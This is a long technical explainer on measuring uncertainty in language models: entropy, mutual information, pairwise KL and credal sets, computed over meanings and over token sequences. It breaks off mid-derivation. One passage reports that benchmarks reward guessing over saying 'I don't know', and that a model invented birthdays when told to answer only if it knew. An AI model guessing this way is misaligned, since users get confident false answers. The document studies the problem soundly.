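# Mutual information and related uncertainty measures for language models, computed over meanings instead of token sequences

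## What is being measured, and why meaning matters

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of the preceding text. Its answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so researchers in uncertainty quantification look for a number that could help users recognize when to distrust an answer. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the predictions of a set of plausible models differ. Many researchers interpret it as the part of the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

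In most of machine learning the possible outputs exclude one another, as the labels "cat" and "lorry" do for a picture, but different strings of text can mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which are the same answer in different words. A measure of disagreement over strings therefore mixes disagreement about facts with differences of wording, so researchers who care only about the facts have to convert probabilities over strings into probabilities over meanings.

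### How a model assigns probability to a string

The basic unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given a question and the part of an answer already written, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and also for a special symbol that ends the text. The course text *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) informally defines a language model as just this collection of next-symbol probabilities. Multiplying them along the string gives the probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$:

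$$p(s \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid s, x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{T} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, and $s_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) writes out the factor for the end symbol, which shorter versions of the formula leave implicit. Without this factor, the product is the probability that an answer begins with $s$, whatever follows.

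Suppose that after "What is the capital of France?" a model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.6, and then gives the end symbol 0.8. The one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The other 0.12 of the 0.6 goes to longer answers that start with the same word, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and some of the remaining 0.4 may go to answers that start with "The" or "It's". So a model can put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris while its most likely string has a probability below 0.5.

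*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the same probabilities can be used to score an existing text or generate a new one. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws the end symbol. A second run on the same question draws new tokens, and one different token early on can lead to a quite different answer. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

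Repeated sampling gives a rough estimate of the model's distribution over answers without adding up string probabilities. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and measured confidence as the share that matched the temperature-zero answer. They preferred counting because the formula for string probability does not account for how temperature and rules that discard unlikely tokens change the distribution of answers, and because some models assign some probability to strings that never end. Apart from capitals and punctuation, answers had to match exactly, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" would have counted as different answers.

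### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory starts from the surprise of an outcome, $-\log p$, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the expected surprise:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for any coin. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.325 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero.

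The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the expected log-ratio of one to the other:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

One can think of the KL divergence as the average extra surprise for someone who expects $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mistaking a coin that lands heads 90% of the time for a fair one adds an average of 0.368 nats of surprise per toss, while the reverse mistake adds 0.511.

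Now put two coins in a drawer, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, and let someone pick one blindly and toss it. Call the toss $Y$ and the choice of coin $\Theta$. To a person who cannot see which coin it is, heads and tails are equally likely, and the entropy of the toss is 0.693. Conditional entropy is the average entropy that remains once the coin is known:

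$$H(Y \mid \Theta) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H(Y \mid \Theta=\theta)$$

Both coins are equally lopsided, so this comes to 0.325. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \Theta) = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$$

On average, learning which coin it is removes 0.368 nats of uncertainty about the toss, and seeing the toss removes the same amount of uncertainty about the coin. The same value appeared earlier as a KL divergence because mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each coin's distribution to the distribution of the blind toss, which here matches a fair coin's.

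Changing the coins in the drawer shows why entropy alone is not enough.

| Chance of heads for the two coins | Entropy of the blind toss | Average entropy once the coin is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In every row, someone who sees only the tosses faces a fifty-fifty chance, but the rows differ in how much looking at the coin would help.

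### An ambiguous question and an unlearned answer

The terms for this difference are "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines as relating to chance and relating to knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the question or the data, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) gives a fair coin flip as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further context or training data would let a language model predict the result with better than 50% accuracy.

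Questions put to a language model show a similar contrast. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, which the user has not named. A model that had learned every release date would still have reason to spread its probability over several of them.

The other question is clear. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so the paper argues that some error is unavoidable: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model that has had only its first round of training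 should be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of them. Later training may not fix this, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

Repeated sampling yields a scatter of dates in both cases, but the system should respond differently to each. For the film, it should ask which country the user has in mind, because a search would only turn up more dates for more countries. For the birthday, asking for clarification would not help, so the system should look the date up or, if it cannot find it, abstain. A score that indicates only that the system is uncertain does not help in choosing between these responses.

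Cole and colleagues put the contrast into a formula. If $d$ ranges over the possible readings of a question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

In the Harry Potter case the scatter comes from $P(d \mid q)$, the spread over readings, and in the birthday case from $P(a \mid d)$, the spread over answers to a single reading. Cole and colleagues call the spread over readings "denotational" uncertainty and say they do not address the aleatoric kind, so not everyone classes ambiguity as aleatoric. Doing so is useful here because no amount of training removes ambiguity, just as none makes a fair coin toss predictable. Ambiguity is also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier count that found it in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Detecting it was hard for the models of 2023. The best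 method Cole and colleagues tried told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 58% accuracy, on a set where calling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%.

Ambiguity is irreducible only while the question stays as it is, since a single reply from the user can remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced by reformulating the problem, for instance by measuring an additional feature. Adding "in Britain" does this by turning the question into a different one, with a single date for an answer. Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails in conversation, where the same uncertainty counts as aleatoric if one looks only at what the user has said so far, and as epistemic if one allows for the next follow-up question. This seems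 right about the labels, but it weakens the practical distinction less, since a system still has to decide whether the user or a search engine is the better source of the missing information.

### Where the plausible models come from

To apply mutual information to a language model, we replace the coins in the drawer with a collection of models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to fit the training data, and many different settings fit about equally well. The posterior is the probability distribution over these settings after seeing the data, with more probability on settings that explain the data better. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network this large, so researchers use an ensemble, a set of separately trained models or variants of one model, and treat its members as draws from the posterior. Choosing a coin corresponds to choosing a model,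 and the result of the toss corresponds to the model's answer. Mutual information then measures how much the answer depends on which model gave it.

Ideally, this separates the two questions. Every model that had learned the release dates would spread its probability over them in much the same way, like two fair coins, and mutual information would be near zero. For the birthday, each model might concentrate its probability on a different date, like the nine-in-ten and one-in-ten coins, and mutual information would be high. But models that haven't learned the birthday may also give the same distribution. If they all spread their probability evenly over 365 days, the entropy is log 365, about 5.9 nats, and the mutual information is zero, even though looking up the date would remove the uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn more generally that the mutual information between prediction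 and parameters is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and that it can be very inaccurate.

Some researchers also reject defining epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a learner that has narrowed a two-outcome problem down to two candidate models, one that always predicts the first outcome and one that always predicts the second. Mutual information is then at its maximum, as in the last row of the table. Researchers who instead measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible would put it close to zero, because only two are left. The disagreement definition seems more useful for deciding whether to trust the next answer, because the prediction is still completely uncertain and one more fact would settle it.

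### The suggestion of 2023

Kuhn and colleagues proposed to attach probabilities to meanings. If $c$ is the set of all strings that share one meaning in the context of the question, its semantic likelihood is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two strings mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 0.9. The entropy over meanings, which the paper calls semantic entropy, is only 0.33 nats, the same as for a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten.

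Their discussion section adds that semantic likelihoods could also be extended to other tools for probabilistic uncertainty, such as mutual information, and that this might offer new strategies for generated text. It doesn't define or test such a quantity, so it is unclear what form it would take or whether it would give users new information. The motive is easy to see with two models, one that always answers "Paris" and one that always answers "It's Paris". If each model is equally likely to be picked, the mutual information between the choice of model and the answer string is 0.693 nats, the same as for a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. Computed over meanings, it is zero, because both answers mean the same thing.

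Kuhn and colleagues left out mutual information. They considered it useful but hard to estimate, especially for very large models, where it requires special methods and a lot of computation. They also wanted a method that would work on existing models without modification. Developers seldom released leading models as ensembles, training several from scratch was often too expensive, and the models were too large for efficient approximations to the posterior. The paper's experiments therefore used one unmodified OPT model at a time, with up to 30 billion parameters, so there was no disagreement between models to measure.

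## Choosing a measure of disagreement

Mutual information is the most widely used measure of disagreement between models, but there are several alternatives, and some researchers think it measures the wrong thing. All of these measures apply to any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, so coin flips are enough to show how they differ. Applying them to token sequences or meanings raises further difficulties.

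### Splitting the entropy of the average

Suppose that $M$ equally weighted models each give a distribution $p_m$ over the same outcomes. Their averaged prediction is

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y)$$

One way to measure disagreement is to take the KL divergence from each model to this average, and then average those divergences. Writing out the log-ratio gives two terms:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log p_m(y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y)$$

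The first term is the models' average entropy with its sign reversed. In the second term, $\log \bar p(y)$ is the same for every model, so averaging over the models just turns $p_m(y)$ into $\bar p(y)$, and the term with its minus sign becomes $H(\bar p)$. Rearranging gives the standard decomposition:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

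The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. For a finite list of models, it is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when all the models give the same distribution. If some models are more plausible than others, their posterior probabilities replace the weights $1/M$.

For the drawer with a 0.9 coin and a 0.1 coin, these three terms are the 0.693, 0.325 and 0.368 found earlier. With two fair coins, neither model diverges from the average, so the last term is zero.

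Mutual information also depends on how concentrated the models' distributions are. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, their most likely outcomes differ, but the mutual information is only 0.020. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) says the measure's main limitation is that it stays low when the models' distributions are spread out, even if they are clearly different.

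The number of models also puts a ceiling on the result. Because mutual information is symmetric, it equals the fall in uncertainty about which model someone has picked once they see the outcome:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid Y) \le H(\Theta) = \log M$$

Mutual information can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of models, so two models can score at most 0.693, five at most 1.609 and ten at most 2.303. If five models are each certain of a different birthday for the same person, their average is spread evenly over five dates and they score the maximum, 1.609. A belief spread evenly over every date in the year has an entropy of 5.9, and it would take at least 365 models to show that much disagreement. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual ensemble size at five to ten separately trained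 networks, because training each one takes so much computation. They expect such small samples to miss the less likely models, which particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Scores from ensembles of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

### From choosing data to measuring uncertainty

This decomposition came out of work on choosing which data to collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces it to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments, MacKay's 1992 papers on Bayesian active learning, and a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues. In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. Examples with high entropy are a poor choice if their labels are as random as fair coin flips, because labelling them would not improve the models. Houlsby and colleagues proposed a score called BALD (Bayesian active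 learning by disagreement), which is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It favours examples on which the models confidently make different predictions, because the label will be evidence against some of the models.

Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Later researchers used it to measure uncertainty about the outcome. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this is possible because mutual information is symmetric. Gal wrote in his 2016 thesis that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and in 2017 he and his colleagues identified the aleatoric part with average entropy and the epistemic part with mutual information. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with developing this split as a principled way to separate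 the two kinds of uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues worked on neural networks that predict numbers, but the split also applies to other outputs.

A tool for deciding what to learn next became a measure of a model's epistemic uncertainty, and much of the later criticism concerns this change of purpose.

### Comparing a model with a stand-in for the truth

Several of the rival measures come from one general formula. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the cross-entropy between the distribution $p$ of the model that makes the prediction and the true distribution $p^*$:

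$$C(p, p^*) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p^*(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

They read the entropy as the aleatoric part and the KL divergence as the extra uncertainty from predicting with this model instead of the true one. Nobody knows $p^*$, so a researcher has to choose a stand-in for it, as well as the model that makes the prediction. Each can be one given model, the average over the plausible models, or a model picked at random from them, which makes nine combinations.

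Mutual information results from picking the predictor at random and using the average as the stand-in. Swapping these roles gives reverse mutual information:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j D(\bar p\,\|\,p_j)$$

It measures how badly the averaged prediction would fit each model if that model were the true one. Malinin and Gales introduced it for models that generate their output step by step, where it is easier to estimate by sampling than mutual information is.

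If both the predictor and the stand-in are random picks, the result is the expected pairwise KL divergence, which measures how far apart two plausible models are on average:

$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_j D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

The pairwise divergence is exactly the sum of mutual information and reverse mutual information, $K = I + R$. To see this, expand $K$ and then add and subtract $\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\bar p(y)$. For two equally weighted models the values are:

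| Chance of heads in the two models | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Expected pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 1.614 | 2.252 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

When the models differ only a little, the pairwise measure is about twice the mutual information, so it adds almost no information. As the models become more confident, mutual information levels off below its upper limit while the pairwise measure keeps growing. The pairwise measure becomes infinite if even one model gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives a positive probability. This can easily happen with language models, because many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest replacing the KL divergence between each pair of models with the Jensen–Shannon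 divergence, which is symmetric and bounded but less sensitive to strong disagreement.

Published values also depend on whether the formula includes the comparison of each model with itself, which is always zero. The formula above includes these comparisons. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) leaves them out and divides by $M(M-1)$, which would turn 0.879 into 1.758. The paper also criticizes the pairwise measure because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble size. The identity avoids this for KL, since $I$ and $R$ each need only one comparison per model, but the pairwise Jensen–Shannon version still needs a quadratic number.

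Schweighofer and colleagues developed another measure for a single given model $i$. It is the model's own entropy plus its expected KL divergence to the plausible alternatives:

$$H(p_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

In the 0.9 and 0.1 case this is 0.325 + 0.879 for either model. The models' values can differ in a less symmetrical ensemble. If two models give heads 0.9 and a third gives 0.1, the second term is 0.586 for each of the two that agree and 1.172 for the third. Mutual information gives one number for the whole ensemble, 0.332. A company that serves answers from one model and uses the others only as checks would probably want that model's own value.

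### Is the average a good stand-in?

The main argument for the pairwise measure is that the averaged prediction may not match any plausible model. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* that treating the average as the truth is therefore a mistake. In the drawer example, averaging a 0.9 coin and a 0.1 coin gives the same prediction as a fair coin, but the drawer contains no fair coin. If epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong coin, we should compare each coin with the coins that could be in the drawer.

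This is a fair point for someone who has to commit to one coin, but someone betting on the blind toss does not, and 0.5 is the right probability for that bet. According to the 2024 framework, the average also often works well as a stand-in for flexible models such as neural networks, and it is the only one of the three that guarantees a finite result.

The 2023 paper tested how well both measures distinguish ordinary test images from two kinds that are difficult for image classifiers: images of objects outside the training categories, and natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. It reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen difficult image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. Across four ways of obtaining a set of models, the pairwise measure did better in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was for models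 that differed only in their last layer, where the AUROC on the fooling photographs rose from 0.694 to 0.813. For ensembles of different pre-trained models, the two measures were close. The pairwise measure scored 0.718 against 0.717 on one task and 0.880 against 0.890 on the other. So the choice of measure seems to matter most when the models are very similar, and building a more varied ensemble may help more than changing the formula.

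Schweighofer and colleagues also found no single best measure in later experiments on a broader set of tasks. On data like the training data, measures worked best when matched to the model that makes the prediction. On unfamiliar data, they found limitations in the epistemic measures, although detecting such data is one of the most common reasons for using them.

### Measures that look at individual outcomes

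The measures so far give one number for the whole distribution. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, instead turn each possible outcome into a yes-or-no question and measure the uncertainty of each separately. If $\Theta_k$ is the uncertain probability of outcome $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the variance of $Y_k$ splits into two parts:

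$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_k) = \mathbb{E}[\Theta_k(1-\Theta_k)] + \operatorname{Var}(\Theta_k)$$

The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. For heads in the 0.9 and 0.1 case, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Summing the values over all outcomes gives a measure for the whole prediction. Sale and colleagues illustrate the per-outcome values with a scan of a patient with malignant lesions. Their ensemble showed almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a hospital would know to collect more labelled scans of those two. The benefit is mostly in seeing which outcomes are uncertain, because the summed versions gave results close to those of ordinary mutual information when used to detect unfamiliar images, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.895 on one pair of datasets.

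Gillis and colleagues use the mean $\bar p_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the models' probabilities for each outcome $c$. From these they compute a weight, or "gate":

$$\Gamma_c = 1 - e^{-\bar p_c/(k\,s_c)}$$

The constant $k$ controls how strongly disagreement lowers the weight. The method multiplies each model's probabilities by these weights, rescales the products to add up to one, and applies the standard decomposition to the result. This changes nothing for the two coins, because heads and tails have the same mean and spread, and so the same weight.

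Their simpler score uses only the two most likely outcomes. It divides the gap between their mean probabilities by the sum of their standard deviations, and combines this ratio $r$ with the top probability $\bar p_1$:

$$1 - (1 - e^{-r})\,\bar p_1$$

The score is close to zero when the leading answer is well ahead and the models agree about it. In an exact tie, $r$ is zero and the score is 1, whatever the cause of the tie. Two models that both give an answer probability 0.5 therefore get the same score as two that give it 0.9 and 0.1. The score may be fine for deciding whether to trust the top answer, but it does not help decide whether to ask the user for clarification or look something up.

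### Divergence and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that mutual information measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cites the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate while being very unsure of it for lack of data. A measure of ignorance should be high in the second case.

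To test mutual information, take a coin about which we know nothing, and represent this by treating every chance of heads $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average chance is 0.5, so the total is 0.693. The average entropy is

$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\log\theta - (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta = \frac14 + \frac14 = 0.5$$

Mutual information is the remaining 0.193. The standard decomposition therefore classifies 72% of the uncertainty as aleatoric for a coin that we know nothing about. A coin known to have either two heads or two tails has the maximum mutual information, 0.693, although only two possibilities are left. This is because most possible chances of heads are fairly close to the average of 0.5, while chances of 0 and 1 are as far from it as possible.

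Wimmer and colleagues think that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other things, be highest for this uniform belief and stay the same when a belief moves along the scale without changing shape. Mutual information doesn't meet the second requirement either, since it is 0.020 for coins at 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.075 for coins at 0.8 and 1. They also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average. This looks like an error. Total uncertainty depends only on the average, and because the entropy curve bends downwards, spreading the belief out lowers the average entropy, so mutual information must rise. Their example compares two beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5. In the 2024 paper on label-wise measures, Sale and colleagues, who include Wimmer, say that the entropy-based measures do have this property.

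Their criticism also applies to average entropy. In the uniform case, the true coin could have an entropy anywhere from zero to 0.693, and 0.5 is only the average over the coins the learner considers possible. The same number would be correct for someone who knew that a factory produces coins of every bias in equal numbers. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are too closely linked to simply add up to the total. If total and epistemic uncertainty should both start at the same maximum, before the learner has seen any data, then aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero for the sum to hold, even if the coin is fair.

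They found signs of this in image classifiers. As training data increases, the epistemic part should shrink and the aleatoric part should rise until it settles near its true value. But in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate also started high and then fell. In another experiment, they reduced the resolution until some images had only 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric part rose, but the epistemic part stayed very low, with one partial exception. The experiment with more data seems to be stronger evidence, because a nine-pixel image has lost most of its information and more such images would not restore it.

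### Replacing probabilities with a set

One response is to stop representing ignorance by a probability distribution. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a learner that keeps a credal set, which is a set of plausible distributions with no weights attached. A common way to measure its uncertainty uses the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The highest entropy $S^*$ is the total, the lowest $S_*$ is the aleatoric part, and the difference between them is the epistemic part:

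$$S^* = S_* + (S^* - S_*)$$

If we know only that the chance of heads is between 0 and 1, the highest entropy is 0.693 and the lowest is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues think it should be. If the set contains every chance from 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest entropy is 0.325 and the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, which happens to match the mutual information of the two coins.

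Another version measures the epistemic part directly with the generalised Hartley measure, which is based on how much probability the set leaves unassigned between the outcomes. If the chance of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, at least 0.1 must go to heads and at least 0.1 to tails, which leaves 0.8 unassigned. The measure is then 0.8 × log 2, or 0.555, and the remaining 0.139 of the total counts as aleatoric. Researchers who agree on the set can therefore still disagree about how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

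Credal sets can lose information, because researchers often assume that a credal set includes every mixture of its members. Under that assumption, the set built from a two-headed and a two-tailed coin contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1, so it gets the same score as complete ignorance, even though there are only two possibilities. Credal sets also don't weight their members, so a single barely plausible model can widen the set a lot. This could be a serious problem for language models, where one badly behaved ensemble member may give very strange answers.

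### Letting the decision settle the measure

Another reply is that mutual information is meant to measure only how much better someone could predict the next outcome if they learned which model is right, not ignorance in general. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, learning which would let them predict every toss with certainty. Someone who starts with a uniform belief about the chance of heads and learns that it is 0.6 is still mostly guessing. In this sense, it is reasonable for the uniform belief to get the lower score.

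Sale and colleagues use this idea to defend adding up the two parts. They define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a predictor can achieve now, and aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain if the predictor knew the true distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the two parts add up to the total by definition. With a loss of $-\log p$ for the outcome that occurs, these definitions give entropy and mutual information. They also note that requiring a measure to be highest at the uniform belief is controversial in statistics and decision theory. Their own variance measure doesn't meet this requirement for epistemic uncertainty, but it does stay the same when a belief moves along the scale.

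*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the more general case that the measure should follow from the decision. If $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $z$, the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is the expected loss of the best available action:

$$h[p] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,[\ell(a,z)]$$

Someone who reports a single number and is scored by squared error should measure uncertainty by variance, while someone who reports a probability and is scored by log loss should use entropy. A question-answering system is often scored more crudely, losing one point for a wrong answer and none for a right one. The table shows how much each loss would fall, on average, if the predictor learned the coin's true chance of heads.

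| Belief about the chance of heads | Log loss (mutual information) | Squared error | One point per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0 |

In the last row the models disagree, so mutual information is above zero. But both models favour heads, so a system that only has to give its best answer gains nothing from finding out which model is right. All three losses rank the other three rows in the same order, with the uniform belief last. Changing the loss therefore doesn't answer Wimmer and colleagues' objection, which applies to any measure based on the value of knowing the right model.

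The decision view doesn't justify every use of mutual information. For the uniform belief, 0.193 is the average reduction in uncertainty across the coin's possible biases. If the coin is fair, unlimited data would remove none of the 0.693, and if it has two heads, they would remove all of it. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, mutual information is the learner's own best estimate of this long-run reduction, and they tested it in simulations simple enough to calculate exactly. With little data the estimate was poor, because the model could not yet simulate the data it would see. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation. This may explain why BALD chooses training examples better than entropy does, even in experiments where entropy was the more accurate estimate of the long-run reduction.

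For language models, it seems more helpful to choose a measure based on the decision it will inform than to look for one correct measure of ignorance. When a system has to choose between asking the user and looking up a fact, it matters whether identifying the right model would change its answer. Mutual information is a reasonable but rough guide to that, and it stays finite even when a model assigns an answer zero probability. But a low value doesn't show that the models can answer correctly, and with only a few models, even the highest possible value may be far below the real uncertainty.

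| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs | Known defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | How uncertain is the next outcome, for any reason? | The average distribution | Mixes ambiguity with disagreement |
| Mutual information | How much would knowing the right model improve the prediction? | Every model's distribution, with weights | At most log M; low when the models are spread out or share the same ignorance |
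| Reverse mutual information | How badly does the average fit each model, if that model is true? | Every model's distribution, with weights | Infinite if a model rules out an outcome that others allow |
| Expected pairwise KL | How far apart are two plausible models? | Every model's distribution, with weights | Also infinite in that case; values depend on the averaging convention |
| Expected pairwise Jensen–Shannon | How far apart are two plausible models, on a scale with a maximum? | A comparison of every pair | Less sensitive to strong disagreement; slow for large ensembles |
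| Entropy of one model plus its expected KL to the others | How uncertain is this model's prediction? | The chosen model and plausible alternatives | Infinite if an alternative rules out an outcome that the chosen model allows |
| Label-wise variance | Which outcomes do the models disagree about? | The mean and spread of each outcome's probability | Epistemic part is not highest for a uniform belief |
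| Variance-gated margin score | Is the top answer clearly ahead of the runner-up? | The mean and spread of the top two probabilities | Same score for every exact tie, whatever its cause |
| Upper minus lower entropy of a credal set | How widely could the true entropy vary? | A set of plausible distributions, without weights | One implausible member can widen the set |

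## Computing the measures on token sequences

The definitions of entropy and mutual information apply to a language model's answers if we treat whole strings as the outcomes, but computing these measures exactly means summing over every possible string, of any length. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens there are about $10^{46}$ strings of ten tokens, and finding the probability of each one means running the model on it. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) derived sampling estimators that avoid this sum. They studied translation and speech recognition, but those systems also generate one token at a time, so the same mathematics applies to language models.

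### Estimating entropy by sampling

Entropy is expected surprise, so a program can draw $S$ strings from the model and average their surprise:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(y^{(s)}\mid x)$$

The model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, so each draw contributes 0.693, 0.916 or 2.303 nats, respectively. The average approaches the exact entropy of 0.94 nats as the number of draws grows.

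Another estimator uses the chain rule of entropy. The entropy of a string is the sum, over positions, of the expected entropy of the next token given the text before it. At each position of a sampled string, this estimator adds the entropy of the whole next-token distribution instead of the surprise of the sampled token. Malinin and Gales expect this to be more stable with few samples because it also accounts for the other tokens the model could have written. Averaging the surprise is noisier but depends more on the particular strings, which is useful for judging one specific output.

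### Why the weights change as the answer grows

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the models. Applying the chain rule to both and subtracting gives a chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(Y;\Theta\mid x)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\,I(Y_t;\Theta\mid y_{<t},x)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over the prefixes $y_{<t}$ that a randomly picked model might write. Positions after the end of an answer add nothing.

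The term in brackets is the usual decomposition for a single token, but with new weights on the models. The beginning of an answer is evidence about which model is writing it. If the models start with equal weights, Bayes' rule gives model $m$ the weight

$$w_m(y_{<t})=\frac{p_m(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\sum_j p_j(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

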